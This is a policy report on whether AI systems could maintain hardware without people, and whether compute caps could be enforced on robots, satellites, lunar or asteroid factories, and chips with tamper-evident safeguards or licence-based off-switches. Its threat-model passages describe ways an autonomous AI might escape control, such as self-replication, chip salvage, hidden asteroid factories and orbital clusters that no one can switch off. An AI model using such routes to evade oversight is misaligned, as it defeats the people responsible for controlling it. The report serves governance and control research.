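Some replication tests involve only software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power without help. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, several of these skills are improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could build or repair hardware. The model would be copying itself onto machines that other people built and maintain, so it would gain a larger share of the world's existing chips without producing more.

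Tests with real robots are more relevant, although most of the tasks are errands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. Commercial robots often combine a language model that plans with another model that controls the motors, and the team wanted to test the planner alone. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and send messages. Six models each tried six tasks five times. Three people who had not seen the building's layout steered the same robot using a web page.

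| Task | Best score by any model | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

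Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models overall, succeeding in 12 of 30 attempts, one more than Claude Opus 4.1. Its average was 40 percent, against 95 percent for the people. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robotics averaged 27 percent. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 percent for route planning mostly to luck. The models kept aiming straight through walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted round the corner by itself. In one run, Claude turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of a bag, lost track of the robot's position and stopped trying. During testing, a model also drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them.

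Those models date from 2025, and two experiments at Anthropic give some idea of how quickly such results go out of date. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the task alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

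Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 by itself in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Both human teams had finished four of these tasks. One team took 181 minutes with Claude and the other took 361 minutes without it. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude.

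Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People using a handheld controller did better because they could see the ball going off course and adjust the next push. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely learn to fetch the ball with more time and supporting software, since a colleague with more robotics experience had already programmed the robot to do it.

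The gains were therefore in connecting sensors and writing code, which is more like diagnosing a broken server than replacing its parts. An experienced robotics engineer would also have been a better comparison than eight novices for testing whether a system could manage without experts.

Tests of robot arms concentrate on even simpler actions. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a 2026 survey by a former Meta researcher, compares three public rankings of the models that control robots. RoboLab-120 is simulated and consists mostly of picking objects up and putting them elsewhere. RoboArena has similar tasks but uses real arms, and volunteers compare two models at a time. MolmoSpaces is also simulated but has a wider range of tasks, including some for mobile robots.

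No model leads all three rankings, and the order near the top keeps changing. Testing real robots is expensive, partly because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Teams that volunteered as evaluators for RoboArena have also often failed to complete their assigned comparisons. Most repairs involve moving an object, but a repairer also has to find the fault, loosen whatever holds the old part in place and check that the new part works.

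### Robots at work in 2026

Factories are building humanoid robots much faster than before, although market researchers disagree about how many. For 2025, CGTN (2026) cites the research firm IDC's figure of about 18,000, while Robotics and Automation News (2026) cites Omdia's figure of about 13,000. For the first half of 2026 alone, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100. Their full-year forecasts are 50,000 and 60,000, roughly three to five times the 2025 total.

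Sources disagree partly because they define "humanoid" differently. The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), but only 921 were full-size. Counterpoint credits the company with 4.4 percent of the world market, or about 970 robots.

The sources also disagree about what the robots do. Counterpoint Research says more than 60 percent of shipments went to entertainment, research and producing training data, with only 13 percent going to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. TechNode says more than 70 percent went to "industrial and commercial" uses. TechNode's category may include shops and hired performers, which would narrow the gap between the two estimates. By Counterpoint's figures, manufacturers worldwide received about 2,900 humanoids in six months.

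Some robots now help to make other robots. UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year. UBTECH's own robots do essentially warehouse work there. Gasgoo reports that they unstack, load and carry materials alongside human staff.

Another Chinese production line shows how misleading a growth rate can be. PrimeBOT's daily assembly capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). It doubled about every eight days, close to the fastest rate that Forethought considers physically possible for a self-expanding robot industry. But PrimeBOT could almost certainly expand its assembly line this quickly only because suppliers could already deliver motors, batteries and chips in large numbers, whereas a self-replicating factory would have to make those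 parts itself.

Humanoids may soon work on AI hardware as well. Foxconn is evaluating them for its Houston plant, which makes servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to IIoT World.

### How long the robots last

Manufacturers publish much less about reliability than about sales. Engineers normally measure reliability as mean time between failures, the average number of hours a machine runs between breakdowns. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) sceptically cites claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours by makers of conventional industrial arms. The figures available for humanoids measure something other than time between failures.

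IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that AgiBot's G2 worked for 140 hours without stopping on an electronics production line, with a 99.9 percent success rate. Even if nothing broke, a run of that length can only establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the mean time between failures is above about 47 hours, though the true figure could be thousands. Agility Robotics' Digit has worked for more than 65,000 hours in total at customers' sites, which would be enough for a good estimate if the company also reported how many times the robots broke down.

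In the best-known trial in a car factory, humanoids from the company Figure spent 11 months loading metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with more than 99 percent accuracy. *How Humanoid Robots Are Transforming Manufacturing Operations (2026 Guide)*, from the vendor iFactory, gives their total running time as just over 1,250 hours, or only about 26 hours a week. Humanoids at the plant were still in field tests in August 2026, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), and experts doubted that they would improve efficiency as much as their promoters claim.

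A robot can also fail at a task without breaking down. According to the website Live in the Future, Xiaomi's 90.2 percent is the best published success rate for a humanoid in an uncontrolled production environment, a category that presumably excludes AgiBot's line. At one task a minute, a robot with Xiaomi's rate would fail about every ten minutes, and one with AgiBot's rate about every 17 hours. At present, a person usually has to sort out each failure.

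Frequent breakdowns would not necessarily stop a robot workforce from maintaining itself. If a second robot could fix the worn elbow motor Lee describes in 20 hours each week, and both robots worked around the clock, repairs would take about 12 percent of the fleet's time. Lee accepts that an AI could manage with such robots if it needed only a thousand of them. The harder questions are whether robots can do the repair at all, which the maintenance trials at Meta have not yet shown, and who would make the new motor.

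### What would change the forecasts

Much of the gap between Cotra's ten-year forecast and Lee's median of 50 years comes from their disagreement over whether robots are held back by their software or their physical hardware. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might even arrive within five years.

Cotra thinks humanoids aren't useful yet mainly because their control software is poor, as was the case with self-driving cars, so better AI could make large numbers of existing robots useful quite suddenly. She also thinks AIs could skip humanoids and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

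Lee thinks building robot bodies is a large problem in itself. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a cut finger heals. Once someone builds a robot that matches a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are affordable and easy to repair. His caution comes from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the conversation, Starship's delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Waymo's cars could handle 99 percent of situations a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1 percent would take.

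Production alone might grow fast enough for Cotra's forecast. If manufacturers build 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, the total built will pass 100 million in 2036. TechNode's projection of 500,000 a year by 2030 implies slower growth, and if that rate continued, the total would not pass 100 million until 2039. Both totals include robots that will have worn out by then, and both assume that today's designs are worth building in such numbers, which Lee disputes.

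The two agree on much of what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would look at robot hands, production figures and tests of general-purpose robots. She would push her forecast back if progress in general-purpose robotics stopped completely. She would also expect machines to take over more of the work at TSMC, in power stations and elsewhere along the supply chain, and would count specialised robots towards this as much as humanoids.

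Lee would give humanoids more weight. If specialised robots improve quickly but companies build few humanoids, he would conclude that people are still needed for the last 1 percent of most jobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He would also watch their cost and how easy they are to repair.

By Lee's own standard, the 2026 production figures count against his forecast, and so do prices. IDC estimates that sales of 18,000 robots brought in $440 million in 2025, or about $24,000 each, although many of these robots were small. But most humanoids still don't do industrial work, and their makers have published almost nothing about repairs. This evidence is a reason to move Lee's forecast somewhat earlier, but it falls far short of establishing Cotra's.

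Yamakawa (2024) gives a much longer estimate in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*. He listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive physically, from self-repair to energy supply, and asked several language models to rate the difficulty of each on a five-point scale, where the top rating meant a problem might take more than a century. He concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take that long at current levels of technology, though human help could speed it up greatly. The estimate deserves little weight because the ratings came from the general knowledge of 2024 chatbots, and ChatGPT also helped write the list.

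### Tests that would measure repair and production

Testing the physical jobs directly would give better evidence. An evaluator could start by giving the system a faulty server of a model it has never worked on, with one hidden fault, and a shelf of spare parts, a few of them broken. The system would have to find the fault, fix it and run all eight GPUs under a normal workload for a day. Technicians would attempt the same repairs with the same tools for comparison.

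The stock model has so far used a guess of 80 percent for q, the repair rate. The share of faults the system fixed would give a measured value instead. Fourteen successes in a row would rule out a rate below 80 percent with 95 percent confidence.

This test could easily be too lenient. People who plant faults will tend to choose simple ones, such as a dead fan or a loose cable, rather than the silent calculation errors that took Meta's engineers days to trace. A robot could also pass by replacing one part after another until the server worked. That would work poorly at a hidden site with few spares, so the score should include the number of parts used. A cable-free rack like SoftBank's would also remove much of the difficulty.

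Repairing a robot from mixed parts would be a much harder test than Columbia's demonstration, which used identical ready-made links. Working robots would get a broken robot and a bin of parts from several manufacturers, without being told which parts still worked. Once repaired, the robot would have to help fix the next one, so a botched repair would show up in the following round. If each repair succeeded 80 percent of the time, the robots would complete four rounds on average before their first failure. At 95 percent, they would complete 19.

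The result would depend largely on what is in the bin. If the evaluator makes sure that a repair is possible, the test is easier than working from a real scrapyard. If the parts are random, a repair may be impossible, and the robots' failure would reveal nothing about their ability. Giving human mechanics an identical bin would help show whether a repair was possible. Even a perfect score would be evidence only of the ability to salvage, since factories made every motor and chip in the bin.

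To test self-sufficiency in manufacturing, an evaluator could lock people out of a small production cell for a month and log any remote help. The cell might make robot joints from delivered metal, magnets and electronics. Running the same cell for another month with its usual staff would show how much output depends on them. If the unstaffed cell were still producing joints on day 30, it would have reached adequacy on a small scale. If it had produced more than the staffed cell, it would have reached supremacy on that scale. Testing for parity would require a third run, with people but no AI.

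A month is probably too short to test self-repair. Ten industrial arms that each average 40,000 hours between failures would have an 84 percent chance of running that long without a breakdown, so the cell could pass without repairing anything. To force a repair, the evaluator could begin with worn machines or disable one in the first week. A month-long test is also only one trial, and repeating it would be expensive.

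The deliveries are a more serious flaw, because a cell with nobody inside could still depend on thousands of people who make its magnets, electronics and electricity. The evaluator would have to list everything delivered to the cell and trace who produced it, which would be a small start on the map that Cotra wants.

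## Are computers and factories in space harder to cap?

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million Orbital Data Centre Satellites* (2026). These would be harder to inspect and stop than data centres on Earth, because inspectors could not enter them and they would have no power cable to cut. But every chip on board would still come from a factory on Earth and leave from a known launch site. Moving hardware to space would weaken control over the supply of chips only if machines there no longer needed deliveries.

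| Type of system | Flown or tested by late 2026 | Planned | Only designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres supplied from Earth | Small test satellites with a few AI chips | Constellations of up to a million satellites | Close clusters that act as one large computer |
| Orbital systems that robots service | Docking to prolong a satellite's life; a battery and computer swap in 2007 | Service vehicles with robotic arms | Robots that replace failed AI chips |
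| Factories that use lunar or asteroid material | Aluminium wire from simulated lunar soil, made on Earth | More laboratory work on wire and metals | Complete factories |

### Data centres launched from Earth

The best-known tests so far are small. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that a start-up called Starcloud launched a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and ran a Google language model on it. Google launched its own prototype, Project Suncatcher, on 1 October 2026. The refrigerator-sized satellite carries four of Google's AI accelerators, called TPUs.

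*Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google's prototype has about a kilowatt of solar power. Heat limits its chips to running for 15 minutes at a time. At the end of October, the project's leader announced the prototype's first AI response from orbit (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them, and eventually wants clusters in which each satellite carries dozens of TPUs.

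The main attraction of computing in orbit is sunlight. In the right orbit, a solar panel can be up to eight times as productive as on the ground, according to *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025). Even so, Beals told NPR that he doesn't expect computing in orbit to be cheaper within five years.

SpaceX is planning on a far larger scale. Its first satellite design, AI1, supplies an average of 120 kilowatts to its computers and has up to 110 square metres of radiators, according to Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026). TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gives its width as 70 metres, more than that of a Boeing 747-8.

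The starting date is uncertain. Nvidia has announced a compact 72-GPU computer for these satellites, with a first launch in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy*). SpaceX had previously said deployment would start in 2028 at the earliest. The licence allows much more time, requiring one satellite by November 2033 and the full million by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

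A satellite with 72 GPUs would hold more than four times the 16 chips allowed under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, even if each GPU were no faster than an H100. A million such satellites would hold 72 million GPUs, over three times the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Those chips don't exist yet, and limiting production at the fabs would stop the constellation from reaching that size, whatever the FCC had authorised.

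### Can a hot computer hide?

A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and a satellite has no air or water to carry that heat away. It has to radiate it. For a flat panel that radiates from both sides:

P = 2εσT⁴A

Here P is the heat the panel sheds in watts, A is its area in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin. The emissivity, ε, is the ratio of the heat the surface radiates to what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre sheds about 830 watts, so a one-megawatt computer needs about 1,200 square metres of radiator.

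If one side of the panel faces the Sun and absorbs a fifth of the light, it takes in about 270 watts per square metre, which raises the area needed to 1,800 square metres. Designers can mostly avoid this by keeping the panel edge-on to the Sun. They can also run it hotter, since at 350 K it would need only about half the area. AI1 seems to do some of this, because its radiators would have to run at about 320 K to shed 120 kilowatts if the 110 square metres refers to panels that radiate from both sides.

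The same computer also needs about 2,500 square metres of solar panels, assuming they convert 30 percent of the sunlight. On the ground, a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and draws no more power than a single ordinary business, of which there are millions. In orbit, it would need about 120 square metres of radiators and 245 square metres of solar panels. The US military's tracking network follows objects in low orbit as small as about ten centimetres, so it could track a cluster of that size there.

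SpaceX isn't trying to hide its satellites. Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing to the FCC, describes publishing the positions of its existing satellites about once an hour. The company plans to keep the new ones within narrow bands of altitude. It also wants to dim them to magnitude 7, just too faint for the naked eye, to protect astronomy. They would still be visible through binoculars, and dimming the reflected sunlight doesn't reduce the heat they emit, which leaves a radiator at 300 K mostly as infrared light.

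An inspector could estimate a satellite's power use from that heat by measuring the area and temperature of its radiators from a distance. The estimate would give the most chips the satellite could be running. A 120-kilowatt satellite could run at most about 170 H100s at 700 watts each. Newer chips do more with the same power, so the inspector would also need to know which kind was on board.

An inspector can't tell what a satellite is for from its heat. Sixteen H100s with their supporting equipment draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large communications satellite, so an inspector could easily find a satellite of that size and still not know whether it broke the treaty.

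### Who answers for a satellite?

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its nationals, including private companies, do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise their activities. The United States therefore could not disclaim responsibility for SpaceX's satellites to other members of a compute agreement.

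Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. This makes it clear which state to ask for an inspection, but no other state can lawfully board, open or disable the object without that state's permission. A compute agreement could solve this problem by having every member give permission in advance.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty is the treaty's only real inspection clause. It opens stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. The clause covers a factory on the Moon, and probably one on an asteroid, but not satellites. Starcloud plans to send a prototype data centre to lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).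 Article XII wouldn't cover that either, because the data centre won't be on the Moon's surface.

No state has yet made an Article XII visit, and the clause has no provision for opening sealed equipment or reading a computer's records. With several days' notice, an operator could stop a forbidden training run before anyone arrived, but a chip factory would be much harder to remove in that time.

The leading compute proposals apply the same thresholds wherever the hardware is, so an orbital cluster would presumably count. But their enforcement methods are designed for buildings that inspectors can enter and whose electricity can be cut off. Negotiators would also have to decide when satellites linked by laser count as a single cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues give an example ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster. About 840 satellites would together reach it if each had the computing power of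 120 H100s.

National laws have a similar gap. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes the project as a way to sidestep the physical and regulatory limits on ground-based data centres. SpaceX has argued to the FCC that America's main environmental review law does not apply to operations solely in space, because they take place outside the country. A company could make the same argument about a compute law that didn't mention space. The power test in the American moratorium bill starts at 20 megawatts per site, and one AI1 satellite uses less than a hundredth of that. The satellite might still count under the bill's other test, use for AI at scale.

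### Stopping a satellite that won't stop

If the owner cooperated, a government could order the satellite to shut down. SpaceX reported that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit as of March 2026, after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation, so it can evidently control a large fleet. The owner could also steer the satellite into the atmosphere to burn up, and tracking stations could confirm the re-entry. That would probably be easier than certifying that chips on the ground had been destroyed, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires.

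SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites by means other than re-entry may weaken this. The FCC granted the licence but put off its decision on that request, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. At 500 kilometres, the thin upper atmosphere drags a dead satellite down within years. At 1,000 kilometres, near the top of the authorised range, it can stay up for a thousand years or more with its chips still inside.

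Cutting off communications is another way to intervene, though a limited one. SpaceX's satellites will rely mainly on laser links, with radio for backup and emergencies. According to an FCC notice, the company says the lasers will carry traffic to its Starlink internet satellites, which will relay it. A government could order Starlink to block that traffic, which would make it hard for the owner to sell the computers' services. But a training run already under way wouldn't need the connection, and neither would an AI that no longer took instructions from the ground.

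As a last resort, governments could enforce a cap in orbit by destroying satellites, but they would be very reluctant to do so because of the debris. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, at an altitude of about 860 kilometres, it left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. SpaceX may put its million satellites in a range that includes that altitude. An owner who knew governments were reluctant to use force could ignore an order that would be easy to enforce on the ground with a circuit breaker.

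### Repair in orbit

Robots have done a little maintenance in orbit, mostly on satellites in good condition. In 2007 an American military experiment called Orbital Express used a robotic arm to swap a battery and a computer. Both of its satellites had standard connectors designed for this, much as SoftBank designed a cable-free server rack for robots. In 2020 and 2021 Northrop Grumman docked vehicles with two ageing communications satellites to take over their steering, without opening either satellite. The company's next servicing vehicle, due for launch in 2026, has two robotic arms. NASA cancelled a more ambitious refuelling mission in 2024 after years of delays and rising costs.

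None of this comes close to replacing a failed GPU on a circuit board. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that upkeep in orbit could multiply cost and complexity by 10 or even 100. Workshops in China charge $1,400 to $2,800 to repair a GPU. At ten times that price, a repair would cost $14,000 to $28,000, about half to nine-tenths of the roughly $31,000 price of an H100 in 2025. At a hundred times, it would cost as much as at least four new H100s.

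Commercial operators will probably replace whole satellites rather than repair them. If GPUs in orbit had serious faults at the same rate as those in the Titan supercomputer, 3.5 percent a year, a satellite with 72 GPUs would lose two or three a year, too few to justify a repair visit. Radiation could raise that rate. Google has tested its chips in a proton beam, but its prototype is meant to run for only a year, so reliable failure rates for longer service won't be available soon.

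A violator under a cap couldn't buy replacements, so it would weigh costs differently. As on the ground, the most valuable repairs would be to cheap parts, such as a coolant pump that serves all 72 GPUs. Robots could also salvage chips from dead satellites, particularly at higher altitudes, where satellites stay up longest. Article VIII makes this illegal without the owner's permission, because space has no right of salvage like the one at sea. Salvage also wouldn't add any new chips to the total.

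### Launch as a control point

Every computer now in orbit had to pass through a launch site. Launches are extremely hard to conceal because early-warning satellites can detect a rocket's exhaust. Few companies can carry large payloads to orbit, and their customers can't easily go elsewhere. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026, but Dina (2026) calls booking launches the hard part once SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket retires in 2028 (*Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*).

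Regulators could therefore count and seal the chips before a satellite leaves the ground, while inspection is still cheap. The number of satellites could make this difficult. The FCC's schedule requires SpaceX to go from 100,000 satellites in November 2035 to 500,000 in November 2038, or about 365 more a day. SpaceX would then need to add about 680 a day for the next two years. At that pace, stationing inspectors in the satellite factory would make more sense, and the factory would then resemble any other declared facility.

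Launch controls can't do much about hardware that is already in orbit. If governments agreed on a cap in 2040, after SpaceX had finished its constellation, inspectors could see the satellites but not reach them. Without new launches, the number of working satellites would shrink as parts failed and propellant ran out. A state outside the agreement could also launch more satellites on its own rockets, although it would still need a supply of chips.

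### Factories on the Moon and asteroids

Limits on launches stop capping computing in space only when machines there can make what they used to import. Manufacturing in orbit is still limited to single products made from supplies sent from Earth. A printer on the International Space Station made plastic tools in 2014, and the American company Varda brought back drug crystals from an unmanned capsule in 2024. In 2025 the British company Space Forge switched on a small furnace in orbit, a first step towards growing semiconductor crystals there. A crystal is only the raw material for a chip, and the hundreds of steps that follow would still take place on Earth.

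Alex Ellery has probably thought hardest about local production on the Moon. He proposes an industrial ecology in which the waste from one process becomes the raw material for the next, so that a small plant can make many products from ordinary lunar soil. It would need mines, chemical plants, metal refineries, printers, motors, and enough power to last through two-week nights. His laboratory results so far, such as aluminium wire from simulated soil, cover a small part of that list.

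Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that machines could get power by building nuclear reactors from lunar materials, modeled on Britain's early Magnox reactors. The paper is about finding traces of alien probes, but it is also useful for arms control because such a reactor would leave unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium and barium, which an inspector could measure in a soil sample.

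The difficulty of making electronics in space casts doubt on Ellery's view that self-replicating technology is a near-term prospect. His designs rely on vacuum tubes, which are far too bulky for large-scale AI, and the plan modeled by Metzger and colleagues doesn't produce chips locally until the fifth generation of machines. Until a lunar factory can make good processors, it has to import them, so launch remains a control point. The shipments would be light and their weight would reveal very little, so inspectors would have to look inside the cargo.

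A lunar factory that became independent would still be easy to find. At night the Moon's surface cools to about 100 K, and a 200-metre square of ground gives off about 230 kilowatts of heat. A one-megawatt plant would make that square more than five times as bright in the infrared. A NASA spacecraft in lunar orbit has already mapped temperatures at roughly this scale. Inspectors would then have a legal right to visit under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, but they would need a spacecraft to get there.

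A cap would be much harder to enforce on asteroids. At roughly Earth's distance from the Sun, a rock about 30 metres wide absorbs and re-emits about a megawatt, so a one-megawatt factory would look much like one of these rocks in the infrared from far away. Astronomers have not yet found most near-Earth asteroids of that size. Ellery also expects that traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. A government could watch the first machines leave Earth and try to follow them, but it might be unable to find copies they built later.

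## Can tamper-evident chips keep a cap working?

Inspectors can't easily visit a computer in orbit, or one whose location they don't know. A chip could carry its own safeguard, which would record what the chip computes or stop the chip when a regulator's permission ran out. According to Ansari, nobody had fabricated either of the two main designs by April 2026, or tested one against a physical attack. If the designs worked as intended, they would make salvage much less useful and limit what a hidden repairer could do, but they would do very little about chips that a machine made for itself.

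### Evidence, resistance and response

A tamper-evident device shows that someone has opened it, like a jam jar whose safety button has popped up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses such seals. An inspector threads a wire through the fastening of a container and locks the ends inside a small metal cap with unique marks on its inner surface. At a later visit, an inspector removes the cap, and the agency compares the marks with its earlier images. Anyone with wire cutters can break the seal but can't easily replace it with an identical one.

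A tamper-resistant device is hard to break into, like a safe, while a tamper-responding device reacts to the attempt. Many card-payment terminals, for example, erase their secret keys if someone opens the case.

Tamper evidence is enough to enforce a cap only if someone will inspect the chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that it is enough for checking what chips have already done, as long as nobody could tamper with large numbers of them unnoticed. A promise about future use needs a device that disables itself when tampered with, because leaving traces won't deter an owner who is ready to break the agreement openly. It won't deter a hidden owner either, since no inspector will see the traces.

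### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a protective enclosure, together with a second processor called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.
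2. The guarantee processor checks the work, for example by counting operations, and signs its results with a secret key so that a regulator can tell they are genuine.
3. Guarantee processors in different enclosures combine their results. A regulator could then learn that a training run used less than 10^24 FLOP without learning the exact figure or seeing the model.
4. If the owner or a group of governments has set binding rules, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks them. It could also block all work unless the owner installs a software update every three months or so.
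5. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of its secrets. They can also blow tiny fuses on the AI chip, which disables it permanently.

The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

Early versions could be much cruder. Petrie and colleagues suggest a custom network card that supervises a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

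Building the safeguard into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to make the old ones useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. But the 2.7 to 3.9 years assumes that chip production keeps growing fast, and a cap might well slow it. Chips without safeguards would then remain a large share of the world's stock for much longer. Governments would get the most from this technology by requiring it years before they imposed a cap.

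### Thousands of small locks

James Petrie's other design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so there would be no single safeguard to defeat. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as part of an addition, and works only with a current licence.

When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero the block stops, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

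The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Suppose a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years. That would produce about 36 trillion old licences, but a new 128-bit number would have about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching any of them.

The authoriser can turn a chip off by no longer issuing licences for it. Because no "off" signal has to reach the chip, this works even if the chip is in a shielded basement or on a satellite that no government can reach.

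Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add the protections found in smartcards and payment terminals. But even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, the blocks would use at most 5 percent of the chip's total.

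The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with about a billion dollars and no state backing. Someone who unlocked 100 chips would not defeat that goal, but would have over six times the 16 chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored.

The scheme would depend heavily on the authoriser. Anyone who stole the signing keys could license every chip, and if the keys were destroyed, every chip would stop. Petrie recommends keeping backups and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a foreign off-switch, and sharing control might also make the scheme more acceptable to them.

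Licences would also change the outcome of Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI. Petrie suggests licences that last for days. AIs that ran only on licensed chips would stop within days of the last human authoriser's death, however good their repair robots were, unless the AIs had the keys or had made other chips.

### What is ready now

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI hardware and rated how close each is to use. Some have more than one rating because they have simple and advanced versions.

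| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' records, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG, off-switches, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments sign |

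The tools a treaty would rely on most are the least developed, with the main exception of physical inspection. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip safeguards need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari's review appeared, it would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments have the power to demand such safeguards because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration will end around 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one.

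The review recommends designing chips to reveal tampering rather than to resist it perfectly. No chip is likely to withstand a state with its own semiconductor laboratories, but an attack should leave traces for inspectors to find. For companies and private groups, tampering only has to cost more than obeying the rules.

This is a sensible standard for governments that admit inspectors and have something to lose if they are caught cheating, but not for an autonomous system with hidden chips. An expiring licence would be much more useful against such a system, though off-switches still need research.

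Location checks are closest to wide use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. In December 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its products (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

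### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are considering location checks too, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Reuters reports that Representative Bill Foster originally wanted rules that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025 and has since become much milder. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that running it would cost $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten extra staff.

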